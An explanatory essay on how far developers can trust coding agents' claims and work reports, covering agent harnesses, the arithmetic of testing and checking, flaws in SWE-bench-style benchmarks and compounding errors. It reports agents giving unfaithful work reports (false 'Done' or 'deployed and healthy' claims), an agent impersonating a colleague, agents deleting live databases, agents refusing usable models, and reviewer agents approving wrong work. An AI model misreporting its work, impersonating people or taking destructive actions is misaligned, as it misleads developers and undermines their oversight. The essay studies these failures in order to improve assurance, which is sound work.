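# Acting on what coding agents say: reliability evidence and assurance in software engineering

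## What coding agents claim and who acts on it

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by editing files, running commands and calling other software in a loop. They developed from coding assistants, which suggest or explain code and leave a person to decide whether to use it. Both use a language model, a program that generates text, so they produce statements as well as code, such as that a function has no other users, that a fix works or that all the tests pass. Developers often act on these statements without checking them, and automatic systems and other agents act on them too. Engineers have long had methods, together called software assurance, for establishing that a program is fit for its purpose before people depend on it. Those methods were developed for human programmers and conventional tools, and it is still unclear how well they apply to an agent's account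 of its own work.

Most figures on how much code agents write come from companies that build or sell them, and the companies measure different things. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes, and the number comes from internal records that no outside party has verified. Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). GitHub, the largest host of software projects,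 counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a team can review before merging them into the main codebase. By the company's own count, agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. The count includes any pull request that began as an agent's first draft, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, so it does not show how much people rewrote afterwards.

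### One bug fix, from request to live system

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and a developer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's message, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action through other software, such as searching the files or running a test. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The session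 log, which stores the messages, tool calls and results, is the main evidence of what an agent did.

In the shop's case, the agent searches for the payment code and reads the files it finds. The model then outputs the claim that an older retry function is unused. This claim stays in the prompt, and the next output builds on it with a command that deletes the function. The agent therefore acts on the claim before anyone outside the loop has seen it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex condenses a long conversation and continues from the shorter version. Bolin writes that in an early form of this procedure, a summary generated by the model became the new starting point. An error in such a summary would no longer appear alongside the original tool results.

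The agent now edits the payment code, adds a package that the new code needs, runs the tests and receives their output. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of requesting more tool calls, whether or not the shop still charges people twice. That message usually contains the work report, the agent's own account of what it did, checked and achieved. Nothing in the loop as Bolin describes it compares the message with the tool results.

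Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined logs of real sessions and describe a similar case in which a developer acted on the agent's report. The developer had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and said that the tables would now exist in time. The routine discarded every database command it received, because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the tables was false, which came to light only when the developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

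A developer who accepts the report can let the agent open a pull request, which triggers continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each proposed change on a separate machine. According to Kumari in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, the checks can include running tests, scanning for security holes and checking whether the change fits with the rest of the project. These checks are valuable because they run regardless of what the agent has reported. But they run only the tests that exist, some of which the agent may have written. If the team sets its pipeline to merge whatever passes, the pipeline in effect acts on the agent's choice of what to test.

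Review and merging come next, and people need not take part in either. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents can, from a single prompt, reproduce a bug, record a video of the failure, write the fix, operate the application to test it, open the pull request, respond to comments, repair failed builds and merge. Human review is optional, and agents do almost all the reviewing. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests this way in five months. This is a company's account of one internal product, and Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without similar investment in tooling. Teams do have an understandable reason to hand review to agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses work records from 718 firms, which adopted the tools at different dates, to estimate what changed on adoption.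 With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so review became the bottleneck.

The last step is deployment to production, the live system and data that customers depend on. In another of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, the agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older version of the code, which was still running because the build with the fix had not yet started. In the shop, a report like that would close the complaint while the double charges continued. It could also mislead whoever works on the code next, since an agent that resumes a task in a new session relies on records from earlier sessions. In one report, an agent described a fix as "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A later agent that trusted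 this record would build on a fix that the pull request did not contain.

### Four kinds of claim

The statements in this story differ in what they are about, and so in who can check them and when.

| The claim concerns | Example | Who acts on it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | "this function is unused" | The same agent, in its next edit | A search of the whole codebase, a build, tests |
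| The outside world | "this package exists" | The installer, then every machine that builds the project | The package registry and the publisher's own pages |
| The agent's own work | "all tests pass" | A developer, a reviewer, a later agent | The test output for that exact version |
| The safety of an action | "this only touches the test database" | The agent, or the person or rule that permits the command | The address and access rights the command will use |

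Claims about the code are the easiest to check because the code can still be inspected. They can be wrong when they correctly describe one file but the program's behavior also depends on another. Yang and colleagues describe a case where the agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still explicitly requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.

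Claims about the outside world depend on facts that are not in the project, and a model's training data becomes outdated after its cutoff date. As a result, a model can name a package that nobody has published or treat something real as unavailable. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found agents that refused to use AI models available to them because they relied on outdated knowledge.

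An agent's claim about its own work can be checked against the session log. The claim is unfaithful if the record of the work contradicts it or does not support it, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. In one session from Yang and colleagues' collection, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request the user cared about had not changed. In another, the agent filtered a checking tool's output down to the line giving the number of files examined, then reported "All clean"; a later check found a formatting error. More than a third of the work reports they sampled contained at least one unfaithful claim.

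By contrast, checking a safety claim helps only if it happens before the action. Technical limits can replace trust here, but they may not cover every tool. The Codex harness restricts its own command tool to permitted folders and network access, but Bolin notes that these restrictions don't apply to tools that users connect from elsewhere, which must enforce their own limits. If the shop's agent reaches the database through one of those tools, the developer may have only the agent's statement about the test database to rely on.

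### What raises the stakes and what lowers them

A developer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before the computer runs it, so a wrong suggestion has no effect unless someone accepts it. Agents do much of their work before the developer reads about it. When an agent reports that it has cleaned up some old records, the records are already gone. The developer can no longer decide whether to delete them and has to find out what the agent did. Harnesses can ask for permission before running risky commands, which lets the developer decide first, but that decision relies on the agent's description unless the developer reads the command itself and knows the system it will affect.

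Errors also spread unusually easily through software. A computer executes a mistaken line of code exactly as written every time it runs, whereas a person reading a mistaken sentence in a memo may notice that it makes no sense. A merged change reaches every customer at the next release, and a fault in a shared package reaches every project that installs the faulty version. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, leaking a password or deleting data that has no backup, and agents have deleted live databases.

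However, few kinds of work are as easy to inspect and undo as software development. A developer can compare the code before and after a change line by line, run the same test a thousand times at little cost, and restore an earlier version with one command. Lopopolo argues for light review on this basis, because when agents produce changes far faster than people can read them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes come slowly. Tang and colleagues provide some support for his view. They found that 90.50% of 16,118 breakdowns between developers and agents led to lost effort and trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. However, that figure covers only problems that a developer objected to in the conversation, and their automatic classifier was least accurate at labelling severity, matching the human standard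 in 64% of test cases.

Easy correction also depends on somebody noticing the fault. A false work report makes this less likely because it removes the reason to look. Reverting a change restores the code but doesn't undo the consequences. The shop can withdraw a bad payment fix in a minute, but it still owes refunds to everyone it charged twice in the meantime.

### Capability and reliability

Much of the public discussion of coding agents concerns capability, meaning how hard a task a system can sometimes do. Acting on an agent's claims requires reliability, meaning how dependably the system does what is required under stated conditions. An agent that repairs a difficult bug in three attempts out of ten has shown that it is capable of the repair. That may be enough for a developer who can tell good attempts from bad ones, since the developer needs only one success. But a pipeline that merges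 whatever the agent submits first will usually merge a failure.

The consequences of the other seven attempts depend on how the agent reports them. If it accurately reports that the bug remains in all seven, the developer loses some time and money spent on computing. If it reports all ten attempts as "fixed", the developer has to test every one, and the reports are no help. Yang and colleagues therefore treat success at the task and faithfulness of the report as separate properties, because an agent can fail at a task and still describe the result accurately, or complete the task and misdescribe it.

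The share of code that agents write is evidence of neither property. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Pichai no longer considers the percentage a meaningful measure. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google introduced Argon, which Mint describes as an internal coding agent: engineers submitted 30% more changes, and rollbacks (reversals of submitted changes) fell by a third. Rollbacks come closer to measuring reliability than lines of code do, but they count only the faults that someone noticed and chose to reverse, and four weeks is a short time for faults to appear.

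## How reliable an agent must be and how much testing could show it

How reliable an agent must be depends on how much harm a false claim would do and how easily someone could catch it first. An agent that wrongly reports correcting a spelling mistake in a comment wastes a few seconds of the next reader's time, but one that wrongly reports fixing the double charges leaves the shop overcharging its customers.

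### When a claim is worth checking

Suppose a claim is false with probability p, and acting on a false claim causes a loss L. A developer who acts without checking loses p × L on average. If each check costs c and catches a share d of the false claims, a developer who checks loses c + p × (1 − d) × L on average. Checking therefore lowers the average loss when p × d × L is greater than c.

If 2% of an agent's reports of a working fix are false, and a 15-minute check catches 90% of the false ones, each check saves on average 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 of the loss from a false report. The check is therefore worthwhile if that loss would exceed 15 / 0.018 = 833 minutes of work, or about 14 hours. The loss might be smaller than that for a fault in a page that only the shop's staff use, but it would probably be larger if the shop had to refund customers and answer their complaints.

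The loss in this rule is an average, which rare disasters can dominate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) estimates risk similarly, by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, and notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If 99 out of 100 false claims about which database a command will touch each waste an hour, and the hundredth destroys customer records that take 5,000 hours to reconstruct, the average loss is about 51 hours. At the same error rate, the 15-minute check is worthwhile even though the developer will rarely see it prevent anything serious.

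The quality of the check matters as much as the error rate. A test the agent wrote may rest on the same misunderstanding as the code. If the test catches only 30% of false reports, the break-even loss rises from 14 hours to about 42. The risk is unchanged, but the check is worth less, and the developer needs a better one.

Under this rule, an agent is reliable enough for people to act on its claims unchecked only if p is below c / (d × L). If a false report would waste 280 hours, a developer who could run the 90% check in 15 minutes should skip it only when fewer than about one report in a thousand is false.

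### How errors build up over a long task

A claim such as "the fix works" usually depends on many smaller ones. In the shop's case, the agent had to find the right code, work out whether the retry function was unused, choose a package and read the test output correctly. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or 37%. To get all 100 right 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

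*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how many steps an agent can complete at a required success rate. The number is ln(s) / ln(a), where s is the required success rate, a is the accuracy per step and ln is the natural logarithm. At a success rate of 50%, an accuracy of 99% allows about 69 steps and an accuracy of 99.9% allows about 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look trivial in a test of single steps, therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long.

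These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If the agent corrects half of its errors in time, the chance of finishing 100 steps with no error left rises from 37% to 61%. If it corrects nine out of ten, the chance rises to 90%.

Errors are also rarely independent. In software engineering tasks, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with only 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one, according to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). For the same overall share of errors, this clustering makes a flawless run more likely, because it leaves longer stretches without errors. If those two rates applied throughout a run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong, and the agent would complete 100 steps without an error 4.7% of the time. If the same share of errors occurred independently, it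 would do so only 0.7% of the time.

The damage comes from an early error that the agent never corrects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. Believing it had asked the right person, it spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

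Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. However, a language model did the labelling, and a sample of only failed runs can't show how often agents recover.

Agents' measured success on long tasks can be lower or higher than the simple calculation predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares 23,392 runs by ten models with the prediction for independent errors. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of those. The average over all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation gives roughly a third, and it was no lower on the longest tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent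 compounding is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet predict. A team therefore can't calculate an agent's reliability on long tasks from its accuracy on short steps, and has to measure it by running the long tasks more than once.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarize repeated runs with two similarly named measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on each attempt, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or 8%.

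A high pass@k is enough for a developer who can tell which attempt succeeded. Pass^k is more relevant for a pipeline that merges each fix as it arrives, because it is the chance of completing k such tasks without a failure.

An average success rate alone doesn't determine pass@5 or pass^5. An agent that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four also averages 60%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. Retrying wouldn't help with this agent, but a team could learn which tasks to withhold from it. The team couldn't do that if success varied at random from one attempt to the next.

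Both measures require separate attempts, each starting from the same point. The usual way to estimate pass@k, set out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to run the model n times and find the share of all possible sets of k runs that include at least one success. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some implementations apply this formula to the unit tests within a single attempt. (A unit test checks one small piece of a program's behavior.) Suppose an agent makes only one attempt, which fails because it passes just four of its ten unit tests. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those tests, only six contain nothing but failures, so the formula gives a "pass@5" of 97.6%.

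It is unclear how common this mistake is. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate it with synthetic data and their own evaluation code, and they name no outside benchmark that has it. They did find a related gap between passing tests and solving the problem in a small trial on one real project. An agent made one attempt at each of five repairs, and its submissions passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests, but only one of the five solved the problem. One of the failed submissions passed all 644 tests of existing behavior but failed both tests of the behavior the task required.

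Repeating a test doesn't correct a faulty grader either. τ-bench judges an agent partly by whether the database ends up in the right state, and for some requests the right state is the original one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the benchmark's airline tasks. This agent succeeds on the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k.

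### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a team wants to act on an agent's reports without checking them and needs evidence that fewer than 1% are false. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct reports in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher at confidence level C, the team needs a run long enough that this chance is at most 1 − C. The shortest such run is ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. At 95% confidence, that is 299 correct reports in a row for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the failure rate.

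The table combines this formula with the checking rule, for a 15-minute check that catches 90% of false claims.

| Loss from acting on a false claim | Error rate below which skipping the check pays | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | 2% | 149 |
| 28 hours | 1% | 299 |
| 280 hours | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 2,800 hours | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 95% is the chance that the test rejects an agent that fails 1% of the time. Such an agent would still pass all 299 trials about once in 20 attempts, so a team that repeats the whole test until the agent passes has shown very little. The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks is twice as reliable as required but has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 trials. A team that wants to allow one failure can support the same claim by deciding in advance to run 473 trials.

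Somebody also has to judge every trial correctly. At 15 minutes each, 2,995 judgments take about 750 hours. A team can spread these hours over its normal work by checking every report and counting the results. A quicker check that misses failures supports a weaker conclusion. If it catches only 30% of failures, 299 apparent successes show that the failure rate is below about 3.3%, not 1%.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

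Engineers who built aircraft software faced the same arithmetic, with a far lower tolerable failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. One copy of such a system would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

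Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this. The first is to repair a program whenever it fails and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

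Alternatively, separate teams can write three versions of the program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the failures may not be independent, and shared failures can be too rare to appear in any practical test yet far too common to meet the reliability target. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that agents using the same model tend to fail together, so nobody should multiply their error rates as if each agent were a separate safeguard.

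Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's existing belief with evidence. An observer who begins with no information and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Someone who needs an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially hold that belief before the test begins. A good record with a development method also gives limited confidence. After ten successful projects out of ten, the expected chance that the next will succeed is 11/12, about 92%.

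Neither argument rules out measuring ordinary reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their extreme target would need only 1.32 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. They write that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but that it is then uncertain whether the simulation is realistic and whether each result is judged correctly.

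A few thousand trials are expensive but possible, so the 1993 arguments are not the main obstacle for most of what coding agents do. They do apply fully to rare destructive actions. If an organization's agents run a million commands a year and it can tolerate one destructive command in ten years, it needs a rate of destructive commands below one in ten million. Showing that by testing would take about 30 million commands without an accident, or 30 years of the organization's own operations.

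### When the model or the work changes

The trials formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same during and after the test. A conventional program doesn't change until somebody edits it, but a coding agent depends on a model, a harness, instructions and tools, any of which may change during the test. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change affects, since results from the earlier configuration may no longer be valid. A team that judges 20 tasks every working day needs about seven months to complete 2,995 trials. If the provider replaces the model in the sixth month, the team must restart the trials under a strict reading of the formula.

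A new model may well be better than the old one on average, but it may not be better at the work a particular team gives it. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that a repair to a safety-critical program can introduce a new fault, that there is no upper limit to the harm that fault might do, and that only a long period without failures can restore confidence.

An agent's failure rate can rise when its tasks change, even if the agent stays the same. For example, an agent might fail on 0.5% of routine edits and 10% of database changes. If the team tests it on routine edits and later gives it a mix of 80% routine edits and 20% database changes, its failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. A long run of successes may encourage the team to give the agent harder work, about which those successes provide the least evidence.

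One way to address these problems is to use evidence from before the test. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. The calculation then uses the least favorable assumption consistent with that belief. In this example, the chance of failure on the next task could be as high as 10% before any trials. After 299 trials without a failure, it can be no higher than about 0.11%, compared with an estimate of 0.33% for an observer who started with no information.

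This method can also use evidence gathered before an update to assess the updated system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work on systems that replace older ones or move to a new setting, where assessors have reason to think the new situation is "no worse" than the old. The conclusion depends heavily on that reason. For a coding agent, it might come from running the old and new models on the same recent tasks, but a comparison of a few hundred tasks would be too small to measure failures that occur once in 10,000. Even expensive analyses claiming that accidents are extremely improbable often turn out to be wrong, as Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*.

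A team can also make a narrower claim by establishing a failure rate for one job, such as updating packages in projects with good tests, and continuing to check everything else. The trials then resemble the work more closely, and the team can tell when a new request falls outside what it tested. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to widen such a claim gradually through staged deployment, in which operators of self-driving cars limit exposure at first and extend it as safe operation accumulates. A team could similarly let an agent merge changes to internal tools before letting it change payment systems.

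Limiting the damage from failures helps even when the agent's failure rate is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the system around a program so that the program doesn't need ultra-high reliability, and putting critical safety functions in separate, simple parts that are easier to evaluate. For the shop, that could mean a database account that can't delete records, or a rule that blocks a second charge for the same order whatever the payment code does. If such measures cut the time lost to a false report from 280 hours to 14, the tolerable error rate would rise from 0.1% to 2%, and the evidence the team needs would fall from 2,995 trials to 149. The measures need testing too, but a rule that blocks repeated charges is much simpler than a coding agent, and it doesn't change when the provider releases a new model.

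## Benchmark tests of agents' work and of their reports

A team that cannot run thousands of its own trials can use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard method of grading. Each task specifies the starting code, the request and the definition of success, so researchers can give the same task to two agents, or to one agent many times. The grader inspects the code or data that the agent leaves behind, so it establishes whether the work succeeded regardless of what the agent reported. Teams that use agents in daily work often never find out whether the work succeeded.

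The controlled conditions of benchmarks leave out much of ordinary software work. Benchmark designers favor tasks that a program can grade, so requests such as "make this module easier to maintain" rarely appear. The agent usually works from one written request, without asking questions or answering a reviewer, and it can't harm anyone's real data. Most coding benchmarks also don't assess the agent's final message, and only a few recent studies compare the agent's report with its work.

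### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that developers solved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The agent receives the original description of the problem and the code from before the developers' repair, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen, and the patch succeeds only if it passes every test. One set failed on the old code and passed after the developers' repair, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The other passed both before and after the repair, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything else. For the shop's double charges, tests of the repair might interrupt a payment and count the charges,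 while tests of existing behavior might confirm that refunds still work.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own repair, so the tests can give the wrong result for a different one. The benchmark understates an agent's ability when a correct patch fails the tests and overstates it when a wrong patch passes. A pipeline that relied on similar tests would also merge the wrong patch.

OpenAI tried to remove bad tests in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of these 500 tasks were flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% (about 82 tasks). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests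 enforced details missing from the request. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a patch without a function of that name fails even if it solves the problem. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra behavior. The description of one such task covers a single problem, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. Even if the other 362 had no flaws, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch's estimate. Because the audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing, it was more likely to find tests that reject correct patches, which make a task look hard. It would mostly have missed tests that accept wrong patches, since a task with such tests looks easy.

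A correct patch can also overstate an agent's ability if the model remembers the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, which suggests that they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

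OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken, while human engineers, five to a task, identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

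This second audit also looked for tests that check too little and so let incomplete patches pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. If 30% of the tasks are broken and an agent passes 80.3%, then broken tasks that the agent passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may come from weak tests and others from patches that happened to match strict ones.

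### What maintainers make of patches that pass

Even a sound set of tests checks only part of what a project requires of a change. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches for 95 tasks. Five models had written the patches, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

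METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently differ, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns an acceptance rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the rate from the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automatic tests.

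The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the agents' claims to have fixed something were false. The agents also couldn't revise their work after a review, whereas human contributors can. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The models tested are also about a year old.

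The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher because its engineers examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR's maintainers judged patches that agents had actually written, most of which the tests had rightly rejected.

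### Running the same task again

A score from one run of each task can't show whether the agent would succeed if it tried again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task and measured four aspects of reliability. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome. Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when the request is reworded, a data format changes or a tool fails. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

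Their formula for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, and they average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The score is 1 both for an agent that always succeeds (p = 1) and for one that always fails (p = 0), so it means little without the success rate.

An agent that always solves the same six tasks out of ten scores 1 for consistency, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has the same average success rate but scores only 0.04. Five runs give a rough estimate of this score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its score from five runs will average 0.2.

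Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while success rates had risen much more. Every model had low consistency of outcome, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents coped well with failing tools but did worse when the same request came in different words. (The conference version of the paper corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so older figures may differ.)

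The results on confidence bear most directly on whether to believe an agent. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to the share of tasks they complete. But an agent that says it is 80% sure after every task, and succeeds 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help a developer choose which results to check. To help, it has to be more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. Models generally got better at this on one benchmark but not on the other, where some of the newest models did worse.

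The study used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general work such as finding information on the web and handling files, and, after removing tasks with known errors, 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Neither is a coding benchmark, so the study's figures don't carry over to coding agents, although its method can be used to measure them.

### Building on earlier mistakes

Work on a real project adds another difficulty, because each change builds on the last. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, starts from the code it left after the previous one, and isn't told whether its earlier work succeeded. Hidden tests run after every request, and a chain counts as complete if the final code passes all of them. Ten models, including GPT-6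 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (both released in September 2026), made eight attempts at each chain.

On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. This gap is not enough to show that one mistake leads to another, because with a 95% success rate per request, independent errors alone would reduce the completion rate for chains to 36%. The agents did better than that partly because some of them repaired earlier damage before the end of the chain. When Cuadron and Gupta also required every request to pass at the time and no working test to break along the way, the average dropped to 39%.

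Their other comparisons do show it. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, grouped by how many earlier requests in the chain were still failing.

| Model | Chains completed | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 93.7% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 70.3% |
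| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Some chains are harder than others, which would produce a similar pattern even if mistakes did no lasting damage. To separate the two causes, Cuadron and Gupta looked at requests that came directly after a mistake the agent had missed. These failed 18 percentage points more often than requests that followed verified work. The researchers then gave agents the same requests again, starting from the human developers' correct code, and the failure rate fell by 9 to 19 points. When all the earlier work was correct, success rates were only about one point lower on the agents' own code than on human code.

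A possible remedy is to have a second agent review each change. To test this, each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished pieces of work, half correct and half wrong. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models from Anthropic, Zhipu and Moonshot approved 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The three from OpenAI were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. The task was hard because an agent had already submitted every wrong piece as finished, so the most obvious errors had probably been removed. Reviewers with more to examine, such as a running copy of the application, might do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution on teams like Lopopolo's, where agents do almost all the reviewing.

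Reliable information from outside helped more. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. This raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%, although the repairs made passing tests fail in 3% to 9% more of the chains. The message came from hidden tests, which a real team doesn't have, so someone would have to run or try the software to supply it.

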